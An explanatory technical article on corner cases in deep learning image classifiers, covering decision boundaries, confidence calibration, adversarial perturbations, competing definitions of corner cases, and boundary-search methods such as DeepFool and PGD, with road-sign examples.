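# Corner cases in deep learning classifiers: inputs near the decision boundary and inputs misclassified with high confidence

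## Classifiers, decision boundaries and two kinds of error

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as a photograph to a type of road sign or a scan to a diagnosis. In deep learning, the classifier is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters engineers set by training it on labelled examples. Engineers use "corner case" loosely for inputs on which such a system fails or could easily fail. The term covers two different kinds of input: those the network classifies correctly but would misclassify after a tiny change, and those it already misclassifies, often with high confidence. *Corner Case Data Description and Detection* (Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues, 2021), from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), puts both kinds into a single set.

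A classifier in a car might correctly label a camera image of an ordinary 20 speed-limit sign, but change its answer to 70 when the brightness of the pixels is shifted in the right pattern, by amounts too faint for a driver to notice. It might also give the wrong class, at 95% confidence, to an unaltered image of a sign with an unfamiliar design, perhaps from a country missing from the training data. The first image is a boundary case and the second is a confident outlier.

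Both images are invented, but the errors are realistic. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) lists reading a 20 sign as 70 among the frequent mistakes of ordinary sign classifiers. It contrasts this with mistaking a school-crossing sign for a cycle crossing, which is usually less dangerous because both signs mean the driver should watch out. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) ran a sign-recognition system on video of Indian roads. The system classified an outlier, a large blue decorative board with white text, as a "direction" sign with 89% confidence. It keeps a label once that label appears in at least three of the last five readings with a mean confidence above 60%, so the error would have persisted from frame to frame.

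### From pixels to probabilities

The classifier in that system is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that sorts signs into 41 categories. Its input is a crop of the camera image scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. The layers transform these numbers into new ones called features. Features in the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in later layers respond to larger patterns such as a red rim or a digit. The last layer combines the final features into one score per class, called the logit, which can be any real number.

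A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Logits of −5, −8 and −10 give exactly the same three probabilities, so an image that scores poorly for every class can end up with the same confidence as one that scores well for the right class. The probabilities also have to sum to one over the listed classes, whatever the image shows. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the underlying premise the closed set assumption. A network trained on cats and dogs implicitly treats the world as containing nothing else, so it will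 divide the whole probability between cat and dog even when shown a horse. Designers can add an "unknown" class, and the system of Mishra and colleagues did label one unfamiliar directional board "unknown" at 91%, but it didn't do so reliably.

### The decision boundary

Every possible image is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. At these points the top two logits are equal, so the confidence is at most 0.5.

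It is tempting to conclude that a confident prediction must lie far from the boundary. It needn't, and the simplest kind of classifier shows why. A linear classifier with two classes computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ for an image $x$, where $w$ holds one weight per pixel value, and switches class where the score is zero. The straight-line distance from $x$ to the boundary is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_2}$$

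where $\|w\|_2$ is the length of the weight vector. Now multiply $w$ and $b$ by ten. The boundary stays where it was, and so does every distance to it, but a score of 0.5 becomes a score of 5, and the confidence jumps from 0.62 to 0.993. Confidence depends on how steeply the scores rise as well as on how far away the boundary is. In a deep network the steepness varies from place to place, so the confidence of a single image says little about the distance.

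### How small is a small change?

A perturbation is a change $\delta$ added to the input, one number for each pixel value. Testers cap its size at a limit written ε, and for that they need a way to measure size. Two measures dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, no matter how many values change, and is commonly limited to ε = 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets every value change by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the full range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

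Which of two changes is bigger can depend on the norm. Changing all 150,528 values by 8/255 gives an L-infinity size of 0.031 and an L2 size of about 12.2. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives an L-infinity size of 1, the maximum, but an L2 size of only about 1.7. Neither norm reliably matches how large a change looks to people. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out that the L-infinity norm gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to a change of that amount across the whole picture. They call the choice of norm "reasonable but arbitrary". A claim that a classifier withstands small changes is therefore meaningful only if it specifies a norm and a value of ε.

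### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an altered image that lies within ε of a correctly classified original and gets the wrong label. The original is the boundary case. The two are easy to confuse, and it matters which one a test report counts. The change must also be small enough that a person would give both images the same label, since otherwise the classifier's new label might be correct.

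Tanay and Griffin wrote that, in the deep networks of their day, any correctly classified image had adversarial examples. If so, boundary cases are not rare, and the number a tester finds in an undefended network depends heavily on ε, the maximum perturbation size.

Researchers disagree about why the boundary runs so close to ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that high dimension is enough to explain it. If a linear classifier takes $n$ pixel values and its weights have average magnitude $m$, changing every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score adds $\varepsilon m n$ to it, so many invisible changes add up to a large one. Tanay and Griffin objected that the score of the unaltered image also grows with $n$, so the relative effect stays the same. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier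 on each version. The perturbations that fooled the classifiers were about equally visible at both sizes.

Their own explanation is geometric. Real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel patterns. Training forces the boundary to separate the classes along the sheet but leaves it fairly free to tilt elsewhere. A tilted boundary can pass very close to the images, so a small step off the sheet in the right direction crosses it. They worked out the mathematics only for linear classifiers, so the explanation is still unproven for deep networks.

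The picture does explain why random noise rarely causes these errors. In $n$ dimensions, a random step typically covers only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length in any one chosen direction. For a 224-by-224 colour image, that is roughly 1/388. A classifier can therefore easily pass a test with random noise but misclassify the same input after a deliberately aimed change of the same size.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

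An input is in-distribution if it resembles the network's training data, and out-of-distribution if it does not. Mishra and colleagues separate two ways for a road sign to be out-of-distribution. It may belong to a known category but have a non-standard physical form, or its category may not be among the classifier's 41. In the second case no sign category is correct, so confidence in any of them is misplaced. The classifier was right 37% of the time on their out-of-distribution video, compared with 75% on video of dense city traffic.

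A classifier can recognise most road signs from a dataset it was not trained on. Valdenegro-Toro's description of a network outside its training data as "basically guessing", with failure almost guaranteed, is therefore too strong for road signs. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled over a million sign images from around the world and tested classifiers on ten datasets, leaving each one out of the training images when testing on it. For nine of the ten, they also left out all other images from the same region. A ResNet-50 still classified 89.0% of the held-out images correctly on average, compared with 92.6% on the ordinary test set. Its worst result was 84.6%, on Polish signs. The training images were so varied that they probably included signs similar to most of the held-out ones, and every test sign belonged to one of the classifier's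 classes, unlike the roadside boards in the Indian video.

Classifiers also make errors on familiar kinds of input. In the same benchmark, the ResNet-50 scored only 83.8% on rare sign categories (those with fewer than 40 test images), even though these categories were in its training data. A classifier can be right about an unusual input and wrong about an ordinary one, so "confident outlier" here means only an unperturbed input that is misclassified with high confidence. Whether the input is also unlike the training data has to be checked separately.

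### What confidence is worth

Confidence is a number that the network computes about its own answer. Nothing in the softmax formula guarantees that it matches how often the network is right. When it does match, the classifier is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

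$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

The expected calibration error measures the shortfall. To compute it, testers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in the bin.

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were overconfident. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further by raising its confidence. They also popularised temperature scaling, a correction that needs little computation. It divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. This changes the network's confidence but not its top class, so it doesn't correct any errors.

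Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found newer image networks underconfident on familiar data, so overconfidence can no longer be safely assumed. One of these networks, ConvNeXt, had a calibration error of 0.094 on the ImageNet photograph collection, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. But on images with the most severe corruption, temperature scaling increased the calibration error of another network, EVA, by 0.034. Good calibration on familiar data therefore does not guarantee good calibration on the inputs that a tester worries about most.

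Even where it holds, calibration is a property of a set of predictions. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and reports 0.9 for every input is perfectly calibrated, as Valdenegro-Toro notes, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example in which a calibrated model assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. Everybody in one half of the group could have cancer and only 20% in the other half, in which case 0.6 would be the wrong risk for every patient.

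A well-calibrated classifier still makes some confident errors. If calibration is perfect, about 100 of every 10,000 predictions made at a confidence of 0.99 will be wrong. *CropCop* (2026) describes a plant-health classifier with 120 classes. Its calibration error on the internal test set was 1.58%, yet it made 82 wrong predictions with confidence above 0.95, 18 of them above 0.99. The test images came from the same pool as the training data, so a change of setting does not explain these errors. Recalibrating is still worthwhile before searching for confident errors. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling to all the classifiers before searching, so that inflated confidence alone could not explain the errors found.

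### Why a tester might keep the two apart

A tester looks for boundary cases by starting with an image whose label is known and exploring changes up to ε around it. The known label still applies to the altered images because a person would label them the same way. There is no such starting image for a confident outlier, so somebody has to collect or generate new images and label them before anyone can tell that the classifier was wrong.

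The warning signs also seem to differ. If slight changes to an image flip the answer, the image is close to the boundary. Low confidence would be the obvious sign that an image has been misclassified, but a confident outlier by definition lacks it. The blue roadside board got past both of Mishra and colleagues' relevant safeguards because they act on small or low-confidence detections, and the board was neither.

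Training on perturbed images can push the boundary away from signs that the network already classifies correctly, but it doesn't obviously help with a sign from a category outside the network's known classes. For those signs, Mishra and colleagues propose methods that let the classifier reject an input as belonging to no known class. For known signs in odd physical forms, they suggest more varied training images.

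The claim to examine is that the two kinds of failure need different searches, warning signals and repairs, and that a tester who has checked for one knows little about the other. The distinction may not be this clear. An image can be misclassified and still lie so close to the boundary that a tiny change would correct it. An adversarial example, taken as an input in its own right, is already misclassified, possibly with high confidence. Ouyang and colleagues instead use one definition for both kinds and one family of scores to detect them.

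## Deciding what counts as a corner case

Ouyang and colleagues published their definition in January 2021 and repeated it that July in a journal version, *Improved Surprise Adequacy Tools for Corner Case Data Description and Detection* (2021). Write $DL(x)$ for the class that a deep learning classifier gives to an input $x$, and $label(x)$ for the true class. The corner cases are then the members of the set

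$$\{x \mid DL(x + \text{perturbation}) \neq label(x)\}, \qquad 0 < |\text{perturbation}| \le \varepsilon$$

As examples of what the set can include, the authors give "boundary adversarial data" and "incorrectly classified data (outliers)", and their diagram shows both.

The formula assumes that the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) states this assumption explicitly in its own definition of adversarial examples. The formula also doesn't specify a norm or a value for ε, so a tester has to supply both.

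### Some perturbation or every perturbation

A bigger gap is the missing quantifier, the "for some" or "for every" that would settle how many perturbations have to produce a wrong answer. Suppose one is enough:

$$\{x : DL(x+\delta) \neq label(x) \text{ for some } \delta \text{ with } 0 < \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\}$$

Every boundary case then belongs to the set by definition. Misclassified inputs belong too, because the definition requires only one failing perturbation. The logits of a neural network change continuously with the pixel values, so a small enough change to a misclassified input leaves it misclassified, except when logits are exactly tied.

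Now suppose an input counts as a corner case only if the classifier gets it wrong under every perturbation up to ε. Continuity then has the opposite effect. A small enough change to a correctly classified input leaves it correctly classified, so the set excludes all such inputs, however close they lie to the boundary. It also excludes errors that a perturbation within ε would correct, leaving only those that lie more than ε from the region of their true class.

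Only the "some" reading fits the diagram by Ouyang and colleagues, which places boundary data inside the set. From here on, "corner case" has that meaning unless another definition is named. Neither of the journal's two reviewers questioned the formula, but one asked what the next step is after finding the corner cases. Ouyang and colleagues listed possible studies, such as robustness analysis and data quality assurance. A more specific answer would probably have been difficult because the set mixes two kinds of failure.

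Adding random noise to each image once does not fully test either reading. A wrong answer puts the image in the "some" set, and a right answer rules it out of the "every" set. But a right answer doesn't show whether another perturbation would have caused a misclassification.

Research on adversarial robustness has long used the "some" reading, with the quantifier written out. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, define the robust error as the probability that at least one point within ε of a random input, counting the input itself, gets the wrong answer. They split it into two parts:

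$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$, is the probability that the classifier gets the unaltered input wrong. The boundary error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$, is the probability that it gets the input right but the input lies within ε of the decision boundary. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) uses the same definitions. Their sum, the robust error, is the share of inputs that are corner cases. Robustness tests usually report "robust accuracy", which is the remaining share. A robust accuracy of 52% means that 48% of inputs are corner cases, but it doesn't show how many of those the classifier gets wrong when they are unaltered.

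Zhang and colleagues also construct an example in which a perfect classifier has a robust error of 100%. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates between negative and positive in strips of width ε. A classifier that matches the strips is always right, but every input lies within ε of a neighbouring strip, so every input is a corner case. A classifier that labels every input positive is wrong half the time, but its robust error is only 50% because it has no decision boundary.

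They use the example to show that accuracy and robustness can conflict. It also shows what goes wrong when ε is too large for the task. A step into the next strip changes the true class, so the formula counts the correct answer for the new input as an error. For road signs, ε has to stay below the smallest change that would turn one sign into another. On a distant sign only a few pixels across, a 30 and an 80 may differ only slightly.

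### Four groups of inputs

Crossing right and wrong answers with distances within and beyond ε gives four groups:

| | Within ε | Beyond ε |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Boundary case | Robustly correct input |
| **Wrong answer** | Near-boundary error | Error that no perturbation up to ε corrects |

The "some" reading takes in everything except the robustly correct inputs. The "every" reading takes in only the bottom right cell.

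For a correctly classified input, the relevant distance is to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. For a misclassified input, it is the distance to the region of the true class, which may be much farther away. If a classifier labels a 30 sign as 80 and the nearest other region belongs to 50, a tiny change could flip the answer to 50, which is still wrong. A tester who only checks whether the answer flips will therefore count too many errors as near the boundary. Tao and colleagues measure changes and corrections separately. Their "stability risk" is the share of inputs for which some perturbation changes the answer, and their "hypocritical risk" is the share of misclassified inputs that some perturbation corrects.

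As an example, suppose a classifier takes two input values and computes the score $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, predicting the positive class when the score is positive. The true class of three points A, B and C is positive. The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the L2 distance from a point to the boundary is $|f(x)|/5$. The confidence is $1/(1+e^{-|f(x)|})$, and ε is 0.2.

| Point | Score | Answer | Distance | Confidence | Confidence with weights × 10 |
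|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.5, −0.25) | 0.5 | right | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.993 |
| B (−0.5, 0.25) | −0.5 | wrong | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.993 |
| C (−2, −1) | −10 | wrong | 2.0 | 0.99995 | almost 1 |

A is a boundary case, B is a near-boundary error, and C is an error that no perturbation up to ε can correct. A and B are equally far from the decision boundary and have the same confidence, so identifying B as the error requires the true label. All three are corner cases under the "some" reading, but only C is one under the "every" reading.

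As before, multiplying the weights by ten changes only the confidence, so all three points stay in their groups. But B is now misclassified with a confidence of 0.993 while still only 0.1 from the correct region. In both versions of this classifier, points farther from the decision boundary get higher confidence, but this may not hold in a deep network.

The groups depend on the norm. Under the L-infinity norm, A's distance to the boundary is its score divided by the sum of the weights' magnitudes, which is 0.5/7, or about 0.07. With ε at 0.08, A would be a boundary case under L-infinity but robustly correct under L2.

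Taken as an input in its own right, an adversarial example is always a near-boundary error, no matter how confident the wrong answer. It lies within ε of a correctly classified original, so it can never be more than ε from the correct region. For example, moving A 0.2 straight towards the boundary, by subtracting (0.12, 0.16), gives the point (0.38, −0.41), with a score of −0.5. The classifier gets this point wrong, and with the steeper weights it does so with a confidence of 0.993, although the point lies only 0.1 beyond the boundary. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, describes high-confidence misclassification as the aim of adversarial perturbations. Sorting errors by confidence therefore won't separate adversarial examples from unaltered images that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence.

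The example doesn't show whether A, B or C is unusual, because that depends on the training data, and quite different training sets could produce the same weights. C might lie far from all the training points, or it might lie among hundreds of them if the two classes overlap there or those points have wrong labels. Distance from the decision boundary, confidence and unusualness are separate properties, and a tester has to measure each one.

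Houben and colleagues report that "outlier" usually means a sample that is not representative of the training data, whereas Ouyang and colleagues use it for any misclassified input. The two meanings overlap in practice, since image classifiers often give high confidence to out-of-distribution inputs. But the confident errors in *CropCop* were on familiar kinds of image, so they were outliers only in Ouyang and colleagues' sense.

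### How many inputs fall in each group

The table of four groups can be filled in from results that Tao and colleagues reported for another purpose. They tested ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. For each version of the network, they reported accuracy on unaltered images, on images perturbed to cause errors, and on images perturbed to correct errors. Subtracting one accuracy from another gives the percentage of test images in each group. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes. Adversarial training means training on perturbed images.

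| Group | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-100, adversarial training | Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no failing perturbation found | 0.0 | 52.0 | 28.2 | 22.0 |
| Boundary cases | 94.4 | 32.1 | 31.0 | 25.2 |
| Near-boundary errors | 5.6 | 12.8 | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| Wrong, no correcting perturbation found | 0.0 | 3.1 | 15.1 | 28.1 |

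For the network with ordinary training, all the test images are corner cases under the "some" reading and none are under the "every" reading. The "some" reading is therefore open to the objection that it doesn't distinguish corner cases from other images. Adversarial training narrows the gap on CIFAR-10, where 48.0% of test images are corner cases under the "some" reading and 3.1% are under the "every" reading. The search for perturbations may have missed some, so 48.0% is a minimum and 3.1% is a maximum.

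The adversarially trained networks also differ in the share of their errors that were within ε of a correct answer, which was about 81% on CIFAR-10, 63% on CIFAR-100 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. Robust accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, because an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure whether or not a small change would correct it.

An error near the decision boundary does not mean that a network with ordinary training came close to recognizing the image. Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on data with 90% noisy labels. It classified only 9.8% of unaltered test images correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes, but small perturbations raised its accuracy to 100%. In adversarially trained networks, closeness to the true class does seem to carry some information. When these networks misclassified an image, a perturbation aimed at the true class succeeded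 much more often than one aimed at any other particular class.

Anyone who can alter the test images before an evaluation can hide a bad classifier's mistakes with changes too faint to see, a result that worried Tao and colleagues. Testers should consider this risk when the classifier's supplier also provides the images.

### Rare combinations of parameters

Many engineers mean something else by "corner case". Houben and colleagues found two main meanings in the literature: incorrect behaviour of the system, which they adopt, and a rare combination of input parameter values. The second comes from conventional software and hardware testing. For example, a loudspeaker may work at full volume, with the bass turned right up, or in humid air, but distort the sound when all three coincide.

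Standards for automated vehicles have adopted this meaning. BSI's *Corner case* (2020), an entry in a vocabulary from Britain's national standards body, defines a corner case as a "rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values" within a scenario. An edge case, by contrast, has a single rare value. BSI's entries differ slightly on what has to be rare. A note to *Edge case* (2022) describes a corner case as a combination of values that are themselves rare, while the first version of the corner case entry, from January 2020, required each value to be within the system's capabilities. Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) quotes a definition from the safety engineer Philip Koopman that is closer to the January 2020 one, in which corner cases combine normal operating parameters.

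None of these versions refers to what the classifier does. A stop sign in low sun, half behind a branch and seen through a dirty lens, is a corner case even if the classifier labels it correctly. An ordinary 20 sign that the classifier labels as 70 after a faint pattern is added is not a corner case, because no real scene is likely to produce that pattern. It fails this test of plausibility even if every pixel is treated as a parameter, which would make the pattern a rare combination of normal values. Whether a confident outlier qualifies depends on its cause. The blue decorative board that Mishra and colleagues' system misclassified as a direction sign is one odd object rather than a rare combination of normal values, so BSI would presumably call it an edge case.

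This definition is useful for planning tests before a classifier exists, because testers can generate the combinations from a list of weather, lighting and road conditions. It also draws attention to failures that no single element would explain. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A vehicle's training data surely includes people, poles and stop signs. The vehicle should stop at the fixed sign and then go on, but with the worker it has to wait until the sign changes to "slow".

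For systems that learn from data, Koopman prefers to define an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. Winter parkas, for example, are an edge case for a vehicle trained only in summer. Koopman also holds that, equipment defects aside, a vehicle that makes a mistake has by definition encountered something it was under-trained on. If every such mistake counts as proof of unfamiliar input, a tester can no longer ask how often a classifier fails on familiar inputs. The errors in *CropCop* suggest that this question is still worth asking.

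### Unpredictable objects on the road

Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, noted that there was no universally accepted definition of a corner case and proposed one for video from a moving car. Under their definition, a corner case occurs when a modern autonomous driving system cannot predict an object of a relevant class in a relevant location. An aircraft that suddenly enters the picture is unpredictable but usually irrelevant to the driving task, as is a pedestrian behaving erratically far away. They also exclude novel or critical situations that the system can predict, because they assume it will react adequately.

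Their proposed detector follows the definition closely. One network predicts the next video frame from earlier frames, and the difference between the predicted and actual frames measures how unpredictable the scene is. Another network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person, which shows what the object is and where it is. A last step combines the prediction error with this class and location information into a score between 0 and 1.

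This approach suits screening long recordings for situations worth keeping, or providing a warning signal alongside the driving system. It has little to do with errors in classifying a single image, which has no preceding frame. It would miss most boundary cases, because a faint adversarial pattern would add little to the difference between frames. It is hardly better at catching confident outliers. Bolte and colleagues count only people and vehicles that can move as relevant classes, which leaves out traffic signs, so a misread speed limit would not count as a corner case. They also acknowledge that overconfident networks will assign unknown objects to known classes, and leave that problem to a future detector that works on single frames.

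### Weighted loss

A more general definition, also from research on automated driving, measures how costly errors on an input can be expected to be. The loss $\ell(\hat y, y)$ is a number for how bad it is to answer $\hat y$ when the true class is $y$. The relevance weight $w(x, y, c)$ says how much the input matters in context $c$, for instance because a pedestrian is close to the car. An input is a corner case if its expected weighted loss exceeds a threshold τ, which for a classifier means

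$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, w(x, y, c)\, \ell(\hat y, y) > \tau$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the true class is $y$, and $\hat y$ is the answer of the best possible predictor.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and τ is 0.5. A smudged sign has a 55% chance of being one tourist sign and a 45% chance of being another. With a weight of 1, its expected loss is 0.45, which is below τ, so it is not a corner case. A half-hidden sign has a 90% chance of being a stop sign, and its weight is 10 because it stands at a busy junction. Its expected loss is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which is above τ, so it is a corner case even though the answer is much less doubtful.

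The proponents of this definition use the same reasoning to argue that many samples near the decision boundary are not corner cases. They illustrate it with two overlapping classes of points. Without weights, the expected loss is high all along the boundary, and samples farther away that might matter more get low values. With weights that favour those samples, they get high values and the samples along the boundary get low ones. The argument is sound for inputs that are ambiguous in themselves, but the 20 sign from the first section is not ambiguous. Nobody could mistake it for a 70, and it is close to the boundary only because of where one particular network put the boundary. The definition excludes this sign too, but for a different reason than the proponents give, which is that its true class is practically certain and its expected loss is therefore close to zero.

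Taken strictly, the definition excludes some confident outliers. The best possible predictor would read a clear photograph of a foreign sign correctly, so the photograph is not a corner case, even if the classifier under test gets it wrong. For testing, however, the proponents apply the same loss to the trained model. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, so a confident error has a high loss when the label is known. A probability of 0.02 gives a loss of 3.9, compared with 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. Once the classifier is in operation there are no labels, and its own probabilities have to replace the true ones. An error made at 95% confidence then has an expected 0–1 loss of only 0.05 before weighting, so it looks like a safe answer. The proponents ask for a calibrated model but concede that calibration is useless if the data change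 after deployment.

The definition works best for ranking labelled test errors by their consequences, which none of the distance-based definitions can do. Its weakness is that two teams using different weight functions will get different corner cases from the same classifier and images. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) objects to the definition for this reason, and because the result depends on a specific model.

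### Gaps in the training data

Their own definition drops errors altogether. A newly observed sample $\tilde x$ with label $\tilde y$ is a corner case if and only if

$$P_{D}(\tilde x, \tilde y) \approx 0$$

where $P_D$ is the distribution of the training data $D$. Schmidt and colleagues distinguish semantic corner cases, in which an unknown object appears in an otherwise familiar scene, from covariate ones, in which the whole image looks unfamiliar but its content is known, as in fog. Once a sample of some kind is in the training data, it stops being a corner case.

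They want to replace lists of scenarios that people happen to find difficult. They point out that one earlier taxonomy lists traffic jams as an anomaly, even though the automated driving systems that BMW and Daimler sold at the time worked only in traffic jams.

The "≈ 0" needs interpreting, because a finite collection of images, read literally as a probability distribution, gives probability zero to every image that is not an exact copy of one of its members. One therefore has to estimate how dense the training data are around the new image and choose a cut-off. For images that look unfamiliar as a whole, Schmidt and colleagues propose using the distance to the nearest training samples, or a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions fitted to the data, with either computed from a trained network's internal features. The density estimate then depends on a specific model, which is the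 same dependence they criticise in the weighted-loss definition.

The definition suits decisions about which data to collect next, but for someone testing a classifier it is only a guide to where errors may be. It excludes an ordinary image in a well-covered region, even if a tiny change flips the classifier's answer, and it also excludes a confident error on a familiar kind of input. It includes an unfamiliar image even when the classifier gets it right, as Mishra and colleagues' classifier did with some of the unfamiliar signs.

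## Finding inputs close to the decision boundary

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Deep networks have no such formula, so testers search for the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Running this search on labelled images gives each one's distance and shows which are boundary cases. Testers can also go beyond those images by generating new ones on the boundary, but people then have to check what the new images show.

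### Stepping to the boundary with DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, proposed treating the network as linear near the current image, stepping to where that approximation puts the boundary, and repeating from there. With two classes and a score $f(x)$ that changes sign at the boundary, each step is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

where the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast the score changes with each input value.

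In the three-point example, the score is $3x_1 + 4x_2$, so the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Point A, at (0.5, −0.25), has a score of 0.5. The step is −0.5/25 times (3, 4), which is (−0.06, −0.08) and has length 0.1. It lands on (0.44, −0.33), where the score is exactly zero. DeepFool then lengthens the total change by 2% to cross the boundary.

Reaching a curved boundary takes more steps. Suppose a classifier has a single input and the score $x^2 - 2$, which puts a boundary at about 1.414. Starting from 2, the steps lead to 1.5 and then to 1.417, both just short of the boundary. The extra 2% moves the last point across the boundary to 1.405.

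The algorithm does worse when it starts from 0.5, where the score is −1.75 and the slope is 1. The first step goes to 2.25, which changes the answer, so the algorithm stops and reports a distance of 1.75, although the boundary is only 0.91 away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't always find the smallest perturbation, but they found that it gave very small ones in practice. A tester can shorten the result by repeatedly halving the interval between the original input and the final one. In this example that recovers the true distance, but for an image it only finds the nearest crossing along one line.

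With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and steps towards the nearest. It divides the gap between the current class's logit and the rival's by the length of the gap's gradient with respect to the input. Suppose a classifier labels a speed-limit sign as 30, with a logit 2 higher than that for 50 and 3 higher than that for 80. If the gradients of these gaps have lengths 10 and 30, the estimated distances are 0.2 and 0.1, so DeepFool steps towards 80, even though 50 is the second most probable class.

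Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported each perturbation's length as a share of the image's length, treating both as vectors. The average was about 20% for a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 2–3% for two networks on CIFAR-10. For GoogLeNet, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, it was 0.19%. With an older, single-step method, GoogLeNet's figure was 4.7%, about 25 times as high. Part of the difference arose because they used the same step size for every image in the older method, large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of them. Even so, a distance means little unless the tester also reports the search method used to find it.

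These averages cover whole test sets, including images that the network already gets wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that moving such an image to the nearest boundary might correct the error. A tester looking for boundary cases should therefore run DeepFool only on correctly classified images. To find errors near the boundary, the tester can run it on misclassified images with the true class as the only permitted target.

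### Searching within a fixed limit

Projected gradient descent (PGD) doesn't measure a distance. It looks for an error within a given ε by taking small steps that raise the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. Under the L-infinity norm, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t, y))\big)$$

where $J$ is the loss, $y$ the true class and $\alpha$ the step size. The sign function changes every input value by the same amount, up or down. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then pulls any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit.

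For point A, with ε = 0.08 and α = 0.03, each PGD step lowers both inputs by 0.03 and so lowers the score by 0.21. After two steps the score is 0.08, still on the correct side. A third step would bring the total change in each input to 0.09, so the projection limits it to 0.08. The result is (0.42, −0.33), with a score of −0.06, so A is a boundary case. With ε = 0.07 the score could fall no lower than 0.01, and PGD would find no misclassified point.

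For this classifier, a search that finds no failing perturbation proves that none exists within ε, because the score falls linearly. In a deep network, PGD can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though a failing perturbation exists elsewhere within ε. Testers therefore restart it from random points. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which made PGD popular, reports using 100,000 random starts per example. It argues that gradient-based attacks are in some sense universal for current practice, because nearly all optimisation in machine learning also uses gradients. PGD is still widely used, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack.

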